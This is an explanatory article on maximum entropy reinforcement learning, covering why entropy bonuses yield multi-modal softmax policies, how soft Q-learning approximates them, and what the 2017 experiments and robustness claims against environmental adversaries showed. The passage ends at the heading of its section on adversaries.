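# Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning: policies with several modes and their robustness to adversaries

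## What do reward, policy, entropy and adversary mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) adds a bonus that grows with the Shannon entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Researchers in control and robotics explored objectives of this kind in the 2000s, and soft actor-critic (SAC), the most widely used algorithm with such an objective, is now a standard tool for robot control. The bonus is reputed to help an agent learn several ways of doing a task instead of one, and to make its behaviour less easily disrupted by changes in its surroundings.

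Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck across a table to a goal, and can take any of several clear routes. After training, someone blocks one route with a barrier that the robot's sensors do not detect. A robot that learned only that route will hit the barrier on every attempt, while one that varies its route will get through on some attempts. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) opens with this case and also tests it in an experiment.

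### Acting for reward alone

In the pushing task, the state, s, is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and puck. The action, a, is the command sent to the arm's motors. The dynamics, p(s′|s, a), give the probability of each possible next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward, r(s, a), is a number that might, for example, be higher the closer the puck is to the goal. Together, these define a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several.

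The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one attempt at the task. If the task has no fixed end, this sum can grow without limit, so researchers usually multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 100. Eysenbach and Levine omit the discount from their formulas because discounting is equivalent to giving the episode a 1 − γ chance of entering a dead-end state at every step.

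Two more quantities describe how good a policy is. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes a, and follows π from then on. The value, V(s), is the expected return when the first action comes from π as well, so that

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a).

In this line, V(s) is a weighted average of Q-values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If we change any stochastic policy so that it always chooses an action with the highest Q-value, the return cannot fall, because the change loses nothing in the current state or in any state that follows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, some deterministic policy is therefore always among the best, provided that the agent sees the full state and that the environment does not change in response to the policy.

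If pushing left and pushing right have exactly equal Q-values, every mixture of the two is also optimal. The 2024 thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that one could in principle combine several deterministic optima into a single stochastic policy. But doing so does not increase expected reward, and a centimetre of extra travel on one side is enough to break the tie.

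*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) shows why both provisos matter. In its example of hidden information, a cookie is in one of two jars. An agent that always opens the left jar may never find the cookie, but one that picks a jar at random on each attempt will eventually find it. The example for the other proviso is rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while a player who chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent.

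### Entropy and the bonus

Shannon entropy puts a number on how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy with a finite list of actions it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A fair choice between two actions has entropy ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A 90:10 split has 0.33, and a certain choice has 0. Four equally likely actions reach ln 4, about 1.39, the most that four actions allow.

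If the four actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the policy has one clear favourite and an entropy of 0.94 nats. An even choice between two actions has two favourites but a lower entropy, 0.69 nats. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so a policy with higher entropy can have fewer favourites.

Robot arms have continuous actions, so their policies' entropy is an integral over a probability density instead of a sum. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026), a recent paper on learning such policies, uses the proper name for this quantity, differential entropy. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is 0.69 for a width of 2, zero for a width of 1, and −2.30 for a width of 0.1. The "bonus" can therefore be a penalty, which grows without limit as the interval shrinks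 towards a single point and the policy becomes nearly deterministic. The entropy also depends on the units of the action. Measuring the same motion in millimetres instead of centimetres adds ln 10 to every entropy, which preserves the ranking of policies only if all episodes last equally long.

MaxEnt RL adds this quantity to the reward at every step. In the form that Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, gave it, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

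J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The weight α is the temperature. At α = 0 ordinary reward maximisation returns, and as α grows the agent gives up more reward for the sake of randomness. A temperature means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ten.

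Because the entropy term is inside the sum over time, the agent gains from reaching states where it will have a free choice later. Suppose a left door leads to a corridor with a single possible action and a reward of 1, while a right door leads to a room with four actions, each with a reward of 0.9. An agent that maximises only reward chooses the left door. With α = 0.2 and an even choice among the four actions, the room is worth 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.39, or about 1.18. The right door is better whenever α is above roughly 0.07. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast this with Boltzmann exploration, an older method that randomises the present choice according to estimated values but does not aim to reach states with high entropy later.

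MaxEnt algorithms compare a policy with a target distribution using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) when x is drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

A mode is a local peak of the policy's action distribution in a given state. For example, a policy has two modes with the puck in its starting position if it has one peak at "push left" and another at "push right". A policy is multi-modal if it has separate peaks in at least some states. People also use "mode" loosely for a distinct way of doing the task, here a route. A policy with a single broad peak in every state may still follow many routes, because small random deviations add up over an episode. Higher entropy does not necessarily mean more peaks. A single bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an entropy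 of about 0.21 nats, while an even mixture of two well-separated bell curves with standard deviations of 0.1 has an entropy of about −0.19 nats.

### What an adversary may change

In this field, an "adversary" need not be malicious. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) counts accidents in power grids and autonomous vehicles alongside deliberate deception. Which part of the problem changes matters more than whether anyone intends harm. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort disturbances by where they enter the interaction between agent and environment. Protection against disturbances at one point may not carry over to another.

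The reward may change after the agent has trained on r. Someone, perhaps a user who also minds scratches on the table, then scores its behaviour on a different function, r̃. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case because the reward function is used only during training. The trained policy indeed never reads the reward, but a person still judges the outcome, and the designer's formula may well miss what that person wants. Falsifying the reward signal while the agent is still learning is a different problem, which Gu and colleagues classify under disturbed observations.

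The dynamics may change from p to some p̃. The barrier belongs here, and so do a heavier puck and a more slippery table.

An adversary may falsify the agent's observations without changing the environment. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses a common formal model of this, the state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is s, the agent sees a substitute ν(s) within distance ε of s and chooses its action as if the substitute were real. The environment then moves on from s. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a single altered transition affects everything after it.

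The agent may also choose an action a but have its motors carry out a different action ã. Schott and colleagues treat this as a special case of changed dynamics, which is reasonable because an arm that overshoots and a puck that slides too far can lead to the same next state. A guarantee about dynamics then also covers a faulty action, but only if the action's effect stays within the range of dynamics that the guarantee allows.

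Finally, the adversary may be an opponent that chooses its own actions. Gu and colleagues built a door-opening task in which a second robot arm gets in the way of the first. An opponent with a fixed policy is part of the environment's dynamics, but if the opponent adapts to the agent's policy, the argument that some deterministic policy is optimal no longer applies.

### The worst case

A robustness guarantee has to fix what the adversary may choose from. Call the permitted dynamics P and the permitted rewards R; together they form the robust set. The robust problem, as Eysenbach and Levine write it in their 2021 paper, is

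max over π of [ min over p̃ in P and r̃ in R of E[ Σₜ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] ].

In the inner part, the adversary chooses from the robust set the dynamics and reward that give a fixed policy its lowest expected reward, which is called the policy's worst-case return. The outer part picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. This is a zero-sum game in which the adversary knows the policy but not which actions it will randomly draw. The criterion is an old one, and *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) names Heger's minimax Q-functions as one of the first examples.

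In the puck example, suppose the left route earns 10, the right route earns 9, a blocked route earns nothing, and the adversary can block exactly one route. A robot that always takes the same route has a worst-case return of 0. If the robot instead goes left with probability q, its average return is 9(1 − q) when the left route is blocked and 10q when the right route is blocked. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 9/19, which gives a worst-case return of about 4.7. When neither route is blocked, this mixture earns about 9.5 on average, only slightly less than the 10 earned by always going left.

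Randomising protects the robot only against an adversary who picks the worst case, can block just one route, and must choose it before seeing which way the puck is heading. If a coin toss decides which route to block, the robot that always goes left averages 5 and the mixture only 4.7. If the adversary can block both routes, or can place the barrier after seeing the puck's direction, every policy gets zero. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) sets up a max-min problem with an adversary roughly like the one who waits. This adversary chooses a new disturbance at each step based on the current state.

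The size of the robust set matters as much as its shape. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this size by a radius, the greatest permitted distance from the original environment. If the radius is very small, the guarantee covers almost nothing beyond that environment. Schott and colleagues warn that if it is extremely large, the policy has to do equally well in every conceivable environment and ends up choosing all actions with equal probability. A claim that a policy is robust can therefore be checked only if it specifies the robust set.

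### Two claims about the bonus

The claim about modes is that adding αH to the reward makes the best policy retain several good ways of doing a task. Haarnoja and colleagues state this strongly, saying that such policies try to learn all the ways of performing a task. The claim about robustness is that an agent with several ways of doing a task copes better with adversarial perturbations. The same paper suggested this in 2017 but did not prove it. Later work often takes it for granted. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025), for example, lists better robustness among the effects of the method when introducing it.

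Neither claim implies the other. A policy with two routes through the same gap has two modes, but a barrier in that gap blocks both. A policy with a single broad peak may scatter the puck widely enough to get round an obstacle. The choice of which policy to deploy also matters. Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019 that many MaxEnt papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. A robot that runs the deterministic version takes the same route every time the puck starts in the same place on the same table, even if its routes varied during training.

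## Why does an entropy bonus make the optimal policy spread over several modes?

The effect appears even when an agent makes a single choice, and in that case it can be derived in a few lines of calculus. In a task with many steps, the same calculation applies in every state, except that the value of an action also includes the expected entropy of the agent's later choices.

### A single choice

Suppose the agent acts once and chooses from a finite list of actions with rewards r(a). Its policy has to maximise

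Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

while the probabilities add up to 1. To handle that constraint we add a term λ(1 − Σₐ π(a)), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − α log π(a) − α − λ = 0.

Only the first two terms differ between actions, so log π(a) must equal r(a)/α plus a constant. The constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves

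π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/α).

This is the softmax policy, and it is the only optimum because the entropy term is strictly concave. Every action keeps some probability, however bad it is, because the slope of −π log π becomes infinite as π approaches zero. Giving a small enough probability to an action that had none therefore always increases the entropy bonus by more than it reduces the expected reward.

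Substituting the softmax policy into the objective gives the soft value,

V = α log Σₐ exp(r(a)/α).

Let V be the maximum of expected reward plus α times entropy. With n actions, V lies between the highest reward and the highest reward plus α log n. The softmax policy achieves V, and any other policy falls short by α times the KL divergence from that policy to the softmax policy. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as matching the softmax distribution.

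Take four actions with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0. The optimum at three temperatures is:

| α | Probabilities of the four actions | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16, 0.00002 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00002, practically 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At α = 1 the agent takes the worthless action about one time in nine. At α = 0.1 it has almost stopped doing so, but it still takes the slightly inferior third action about one time in six. At α = 0.01 only the two best actions are left. For any two actions a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is

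π(a)/π(b) = exp((r(a) − r(b))/α),

so what matters is the gap in reward measured in units of α. An action that is worse by α is about 2.7 times less likely, and one that is worse by 10α is about 22,000 times less likely. "Several good ways of doing a task" therefore has a fairly exact meaning here: the ways whose value is within a few α of the best.

When two actions are tied, any split of probability between them earns the same reward, but adding the bonus with any positive α makes an even split the only optimal one. A small difference in reward shifts that split only slightly. If one of two otherwise equal routes is longer and earns 0.01 less reward, an agent with α = 0.1 still takes it about 47.5% of the time.

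If the reward is the logarithm of some payoff and α = 1, the softmax policy chooses each action in proportion to its payoff. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Eysenbach and Levine (2019) cite reports of it in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. They also point out that the axioms of utility theory justify maximising expected reward, but not adding an entropy term. The softmax policy maximises the sum of reward and entropy, so it earns less expected reward than a policy that maximises reward alone. In the table, the difference is 0.14 at α = 1.

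### Many steps

In a task with a fixed end, the last decision is exactly the problem above. One step earlier, an action's worth is its immediate reward plus the soft value of the state it leads to, and with those totals in place of the rewards the agent again faces a single choice. Working backwards in this way gives the soft Bellman equations, which Haarnoja and colleagues state for continuous actions with an integral in place of the sum:

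Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/α).

The soft Q-function includes the entropy of all later action choices, but the entropy of the current choice enters only through V_soft. As α goes to zero, the second line becomes a maximum over actions, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

If the task has no fixed end, we can start from any bounded guess and apply the first two equations repeatedly. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that this converges to the solution if one exists and the integral of exp(Q_soft/α) over all actions is finite. Motors with limited torque meet the second condition when Q_soft is bounded. But if an action could be any real number and the reward levelled off for large actions instead of falling, the agent could always gain entropy by spreading its actions further, so no policy would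 be optimal.

These ideas are older than deep reinforcement learning. Haarnoja and colleagues trace such optimisation problems to Kappen (2005), Todorov (2007) and Ziebart and colleagues (2008). The 2008 paper was about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Haarnoja and colleagues refer to Ziebart's 2010 thesis and their own appendix for a proof of the soft Bellman equation. They say the earlier methods mostly stored values in tables or restricted the policy to a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, which kept those methods from representing an arbitrary softmax policy over continuous actions.

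Future entropy reversed the agent's decision in the two-door example, and the soft Bellman equations also give the probability of each choice. Suppose a robot starts at a fork. The left branch has a single route with a return of 1.0, while the right branch leads to a junction with eight routes, each with a return of 0.9. Returns are undiscounted and α = 0.1. The left branch has a soft Q-value of 1.0, and the right branch has 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 8, or about 1.11. The optimal policy therefore goes right about 75% of the time and left about 25%. The best route is still the most likely one, since each of the other eight is taken only about 9% of the time. But about three attempts in four use an inferior route, so the average return is 0.925.

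Boltzmann exploration at the same temperature gives nearly the opposite result. It applies the softmax formula to ordinary Q-values, which are 1.0 on the left and 0.9 on the right, so it goes left about 73% of the time. Both agents choose evenly among the eight routes at the junction. They differ only at the fork, where the MaxEnt agent prefers the right branch at any temperature above 0.1/ln 8, or about 0.048.

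The eight routes may differ only in ways that don't matter to a person. Eight motor commands that all push the puck through the same gap raise the soft value just as much as eight separate gaps would. A high temperature can also make the number of choices outweigh their quality, which is one way the bonus does harm. At α = 1, the robot would go right more than half the time even if all eight routes had a return of −1.

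### Weighting whole routes

There is a shorter way to get the 75%. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the sequence of actions determines the whole route. By the chain rule for entropy, the expected sum of the entropies at the states along the way then equals the entropy of the distribution over complete routes. So we can treat each route as a single action whose reward is the route's return, and the one-choice formula gives

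probability of a route ∝ exp(return/α).

For the fork, the left branch has weight exp(10) and the right branch has weight 8 × exp(9), so the right branch gets 75% of the probability, as before. The formula gives every complete solution a share that depends only on how good it is, which is why MaxEnt RL appeals to people who want an agent to learn many solutions. The formula requires an undiscounted return, because discounting reduces the weight on the entropy of later choices and the chain rule no longer applies.

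It also fails when the dynamics are random. Eysenbach and Levine write the MaxEnt objective, with α = 1, as a KL divergence from the policy's distribution over routes to a target distribution. The target weights each route by exp(return) times the probability of its random transitions. The transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, leaving the sum of reward and entropy, as Sanokowski, Patil and Knoll (2025) show in *A Diffusion Model Framework for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. But the agent controls only its actions, so it generally cannot match a target that makes favorable transitions more likely than they really are.

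For example, suppose a safe action returns 0.9, while a risky action returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent learns the outcome only after acting. At α = 0.1, the target distribution puts 58% of its weight on the risky action, nearly all of it on cases where the return is 1. The soft Bellman equations use the ordinary average over chance outcomes, so the risky action has a value of 0.5, and the optimal policy takes it only 1.8% of the time. Its two outcomes are equally likely under the optimal policy, although exp(return/α) differs between them by a factor of 22,000.

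Some accounts of reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference suggest maximising the average of exp(return/α) directly. Eysenbach and Levine show that this leads to risk-seeking behaviour, because variation in the return raises the average of its exponential. In the example, such an agent would always gamble.

### Two peaks on a circle

For a later revision of their paper, Sanokowski and colleagues designed a task in which an optimal policy for reward alone may have one peak while the MaxEnt optimum always has two. The state is one of eight headings on a circle, 45° apart. The action a is a number between −1 and 1 that stands for a turn of up to 90° in either direction. The reward depends only on the action:

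r(a) = 1 − 0.15(1 − 4a²)² if |a| ≤ ½

r(a) = 1 − ((4a² − 1)/3)² if |a| > ½.

It peaks at 1 when a = ½ and a = −½, dips to 0.85 at a = 0, and falls to 0 at the two ends. A positive action turns the heading 45° one way, and any other action turns it 45° the other way.

An agent that always chooses a = ½ earns 1 at every step, and no policy can do better. Always choosing −½ is just as good, and so is any mixture of the two, so maximising reward alone does not favour a policy that keeps both.

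For the MaxEnt agent, all eight headings have the same soft value because they offer the same rewards and the same future. The soft Q-function is therefore the reward plus a constant, and the optimal policy in every state is proportional to exp(r(a)/α). This policy has two equal peaks at any positive temperature α, but they are shallower at higher temperatures. The density at a peak is about 4.5 times the density at a = 0 when α = 0.1, but only 1.16 times when α = 1.

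Suppose we remove the second peak from the optimal policy at α = 0.1 by removing all negative actions and doubling the density of the positive ones. The reward is symmetrical, so the average reward stays at about 0.95 per step. The entropy falls by ln 2, which lowers the objective by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 per step. The entropy bonus is the only part of the objective that favours keeping both directions.

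The task also shows how easily one can misjudge whether a policy is multi-modal. An agent that always turns the same way visits all eight headings equally often, so it looks as varied as possible when only visited states are counted. Sanokowski and colleagues conclude that neither the reward nor the entropy of the visited states is a sufficient measure. They suggest using the entropy of entire sequences of states and actions instead, but this is hard to estimate reliably in high-dimensional control problems.

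### Spread is not the same as several peaks

The softmax policy has its peaks exactly where the soft Q-function does, because the exponential function is increasing. The entropy of the present choice therefore never creates a peak. For example, if the reward for a single choice is −a², the optimal policy is a bell curve with variance α/2, and raising the temperature α widens the curve but leaves it with one peak. In a longer task, changing α can make peaks appear or vanish, because it also changes the soft Q-function, which includes entropy from later choices.

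Whether real tasks have several peaks is therefore an empirical question. *HA-DiPO* (2026), a paper on pairs of dissimilar robots that carry a load together, reports a value estimate with two separate peaks at one state the robots visited. One peak corresponded to both robots driving forward, and the other to one robot reversing while its partner advanced, which turns the load.

Entropy also does not measure how far apart the actions are. Suppose one reward is high over a single interval of width 2, another is equally high over two distant intervals of width 1 each, and both are very low everywhere else. In both cases, the best policy is close to uniform over the good actions and has an entropy of about ln 2, so the agent gains nothing extra from having two distinct options.

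Wang, Liu and Pan (2025), in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization*, also criticise entropy bonuses for favouring more uniform policies without specifically favouring multi-modal ones. They instead reward the average logarithm of the distance between two actions drawn independently from the policy. This measure distinguishes the single interval, where it is −0.81, from the two intervals, where it is about 0.40 if their centres are 10 apart.

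When there are several peaks, their widths and heights determine how much probability each one gets. Near a peak of height Qᵢ, we can approximate the soft Q-function by Qᵢ − (a − aᵢ)²/(2wᵢ²), where wᵢ measures the peak's width. If the temperature is low enough that the peaks of the policy barely overlap, the area under peak i is proportional to

wᵢ exp(Qᵢ/α).

If two peaks are equally high but one is twice as wide, the wider one gets twice the probability. This ratio multiplies across action dimensions, so for an arm with seven joints, a peak that is twice as wide in every direction gets 2⁷ = 128 times the probability. At α = 0.1, the wider peak would still get as much probability as the narrower one if its soft Q-value were 0.49 lower. The policy can therefore choose a way of doing the task that tolerates imprecise actions more often than a better one that requires precision.

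A peak's relative probability depends exponentially on its height. If two peaks have the same width and one is lower by 0.1, the lower one gets 27% of the probability at α = 0.1 but less than 0.005% at α = 0.01. Haarnoja and colleagues remark that MaxEnt policies try to learn all the ways of performing a task. This is true in the sense that every way has a nonzero probability, but at α = 0.01 the robot would need about 22,000 attempts on average to use the lower peak once.

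In the blocked-puck example, the left route earned 10, the right route earned 9, and the best defence went left slightly less than half the time. A softmax policy over these returns always favours the left route, so it cannot match that defence at any temperature. At α = 1 it goes left 73% of the time, and its worst-case return is about 2.4. As α rises, the split approaches 50:50 and the worst-case return approaches 4.5, still below the 4.7 that the best defence guarantees. MaxEnt RL on the original reward therefore does better than a single fixed route but does not solve the adversary's game.

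All these results also assume that the policy can take any shape. With a restricted policy class, more entropy can pull the policy away from the good actions. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) shows this with a single choice whose reward has two bell-shaped peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The experimenters optimised each policy class from 100 random starting points at several temperatures. At low temperatures, the best single Gaussian covered one of the peaks. At temperatures of α = 0.26 and 0.3, it moved to the middle, where its expected reward was lower and its entropy much higher. A mixture of Gaussians kept one component on each peak and got both high reward and high entropy.

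*HA-DiPO* includes a similar test with actions between −2 and 2, high-reward regions near −1 and 1, and α = 0.1. It compares a Gaussian policy squashed to fit the action range with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through a series of learned steps. Both policies trained directly on the known reward, so errors in a learned Q-function could not affect the results. The diffusion policy kept both modes in all three training runs. The Gaussian either concentrated on one mode or spread its actions across the low-reward region between the two modes. The sum of reward and weighted entropy averaged 0.83 for the diffusion policy and 0.65 for the Gaussian.

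## How does soft Q-learning learn such a policy, and what did its experiments test?

The softmax policy is simple to compute when there are four actions with known values. It is harder to compute for a robot arm, which has a continuous range of possible actions whose values the agent has to estimate from experience. Haarnoja and colleagues presented soft Q-learning, an algorithm for this harder case, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017.

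Soft Q-learning trains two neural networks. One estimates the soft Q-function. The other, the sampling network, turns random numbers into actions, and training moves the distribution of those actions towards the softmax policy. The agent alternates between acting in its environment and updating both networks.

### Learning the soft Q-function

Soft Q-learning is a practical version of soft Q-iteration, which applies the soft Bellman equations repeatedly. To prove that soft Q-iteration converges, Haarnoja and colleagues take two guesses at the soft Q-function that differ by at most ε for any state and action. Raising every Q-value by ε raises the soft value by exactly ε, so the soft values of the two guesses also differ by at most ε. The next round multiplies this difference by the discount factor γ, so the new Q-functions differ by at most γε. With γ = 0.99, any error in the initial guess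 shrinks a hundredfold in about 460 rounds. Because each round shrinks the difference between any two guesses, the equations also have only one bounded solution.

A real agent cannot update every state and action, and it cannot compute the integral in the soft value exactly. Soft Q-learning estimates the integral by importance sampling, which rewrites it as an average over random actions:

V_soft(s) = α log E[ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / q(a) ], with a drawn from q.

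Here q can be any probability density that covers all the actions. Dividing by q(a) corrects for q drawing some actions more often than others. In the experiments, the average was over 50 draws.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q. A uniform density is the simplest option, but it works badly when actions have many dimensions. If the good actions occupy a tenth of the range of each of seven joints, only one uniform draw in ten million lands among them. A batch of 50 will almost always miss them, and the estimated soft value will be far too low. If q is instead the softmax policy itself, the ratio inside the average equals exp(V_soft/α) for every action, so a single draw gives the exact soft value.

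The sampling network is a natural choice for q because it is meant to approximate the softmax policy. But using it as q requires the probability density of each action it produces. The algorithm can calculate this density from how the network stretches or compresses its random inputs, but early in training the network often compresses them so severely that the calculation fails. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore suggest drawing actions uniformly at first and switching to the network later.

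With an estimate of the soft value available, the Q-network can learn by reducing the squared Bellman error,

J(θ) = ½ E[ ( r(s, a) + γ V_soft(s′) − Q_θ(s, a) )² ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The agent stores each state, action, reward and next state in a memory, and each update uses a random batch of 64 such records. The V_soft in this formula comes from an older copy of the Q-network. In most of the experiments the copy stayed fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, because refreshing it too often could destabilise training. The error would have to be zero at every state and action for Q_θ to be the true soft Q-function. A network that fits a limited set of records only approximates this, so the convergence proof for soft Q-iteration does not guarantee that soft Q-learning converges.

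### Drawing actions from it

Even with a perfect soft Q-function, the robot still needs a way to draw actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft/α). Markov chain Monte Carlo, the traditional way to sample from such distributions, takes many small random steps to produce one sample, which is too slow for a robot acting in real time. The sampling network needs only one pass to compute an action a = f(ξ; s) from the state s and a fresh set of Gaussian random numbers ξ, so the same state can lead to different actions.

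Haarnoja and colleagues trained this network with a method that Liu and Wang developed for Bayesian statistics in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016). It moves a set of points step by step until they resemble draws from a target distribution. It needs only the gradient of the target's log density, which does not depend on the normalising constant. This suits the softmax policy, whose normalising constant is the difficult integral.

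If the current samples are a₁, …, a_M, the method moves an action a in the direction

Δ(a) = (1/M) Σⱼ [ κ(aⱼ, a) ∇Q_soft(s, aⱼ) + α ∇κ(aⱼ, a) ],

where both gradients are with respect to aⱼ. The kernel κ measures how close two actions are. In this algorithm it is exp(−‖aⱼ − a‖²/h), which equals 1 when the actions coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, over a range set by h.

The ∇Q_soft term moves the action towards higher soft Q-values, using the gradients at nearby samples. The ∇κ term equals (2/h)(a − aⱼ)κ(aⱼ, a) for this kernel, so it pushes the action away from its neighbours. The temperature α multiplies this repulsion, so policies with a higher α spread further.

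Suppose the soft Q-function is −a²/2, which peaks at zero, and two samples sit at x and −x with h = 1. The forces on them balance when x² = ¼ ln(1 + 4α). At α = 0.1, the samples rest at about ±0.29, while the exact softmax policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.32. Without the repulsion, both samples slide to zero. Liu and Wang describe the same collapse as h approaches zero, when each point climbs to a local peak on its own. With one point, their method reduces to ordinary gradient ascent.

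To transfer these movements to the network, *Learning to Draw Samples* (2016) uses the chain rule to adjust the network's parameters so that its outputs shift in the direction Δ. Without the repulsion, the update would follow only the slope of the log density, and the network would learn to find the most probable output instead of drawing from the whole distribution.

This explains why soft Q-learning resembles deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used algorithm for continuous control that had appeared two years earlier. DDPG trains a deterministic policy by adjusting its action to increase the learned Q-value. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that without the kernel term, their update would also move toward a single best action. DDPG also uses ordinary Q-values instead of soft ones, so a comparison between the two algorithms varies both the objective and the sampler.

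Repulsion keeps samples apart but does not ensure that each peak gets the right share of them. The slope near a peak depends on the peak's shape, not its height. In the earlier example of two equally wide peaks, the lower one should get 27% of the probability at α = 0.1. If the peaks are a distance of 1 apart and 32 samples start out evenly divided between them, the 2017 paper's rule for setting h gives a kernel value of only about 0.001 between the two groups. Each group then settles almost independently of the other, and the split stays close to even. The shares can therefore depend on where the network's outputs were early in training.

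### The experiments of 2017

Haarnoja and colleagues asked whether soft Q-learning captures several modes, whether this helps exploration, and whether the resulting policy is a good starting point for learning other tasks. They ran all their experiments in simulation and compared soft Q-learning with DDPG. They also added random noise to both algorithms' actions, so DDPG had some randomness to help it explore.

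In the simplest task, a point moves in a plane, starting at the centre of four symmetrically placed goals. Each action is a velocity with two components between −1 and 1, and an attempt lasts 20 steps. The reward is the sum of four bell-shaped bumps, one at each goal. The temperature was 10, compared with 0.1 in the snake and maze experiments and in pretraining. After training, the paths from soft Q-learning led to all four goals, while those from a DDPG policy led to only one.

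The policy's shape also changed with position. At one location between two goals, the soft Q-function had two peaks and the sampled actions fell around both, while at another location it had only one peak. These results show that the sampling network can represent several modes, in both senses of the word, but the evidence is limited to plotted paths and action samples, with no count of how often the point reached each goal. Because the goals are equally good, the task also cannot test whether the algorithm gives unequal modes the correct probabilities. Later researchers have used the same task to compare newer algorithms.

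The exploration experiments used simulated bodies that were harder to control. One was a swimming snake that earned reward for its speed along one axis, in either direction, and a larger reward for crossing a finish line far enough forward. An agent that settles early on swimming backward never finds the finish line. All of the soft Q-learning runs ended up swimming forward, as did 80% of the DDPG runs. The other 20% of the DDPG runs ended up swimming backward.

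In the other exploration task, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze to a target, and its reward increased as it got closer. Two passages looked identical at first, but a barrier blocked the upper one. All the soft Q-learning runs found the way through the lower passage, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If each algorithm had ten, as in the fine-tuning experiment, DDPG failed twice with the snake and four times in the maze. If the two algorithms were equally reliable, both snake failures would be DDPG's by chance about one time in four, and all four maze failures about one time in 23. Both results therefore favor soft Q-learning, but the maze result is stronger evidence.

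The snake experiment also shows that having several modes can help an agent learn even if its final policy doesn't keep them all. Soft Q-learning kept trying both directions until it found the finish line, then committed to swimming forward. The softmax formula predicts this if the bonus for reaching the line is worth many times α.

The last experiment tested the reuse of a trained policy. Haarnoja and colleagues first trained the four-legged robot in an open space, with a reward equal to its speed in any direction. The robot trained with soft Q-learning ran in a different direction on each attempt, whereas the one trained with DDPG always ran in the same arbitrary direction. They tried four temperatures for this stage, with α ranging from 10 down to 0.01. At lower temperatures, the speed reward carried more weight and the robot covered more ground, but at 0.01 its paths bunched together.

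They then moved the robot to a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped maze, and continued training there. Over ten runs per method, the robot that had started with soft Q-learning learned these tasks faster than one trained from scratch with DDPG. Practice alone doesn't explain this advantage, because a robot that had practised in the open space with DDPG had learned to move in one fixed direction, which turned out to be a poor starting point.

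The variety was a useful starting point for learning a new policy, but fine-tuning deliberately removed the randomness, so the new policy was close to deterministic. Within the first 20 of 200 training rounds, the temperature fell to 0.001 and the number of different random inputs to the sampling network fell to one, after which the network always gave the same action for the same state.

### The claim about adversaries

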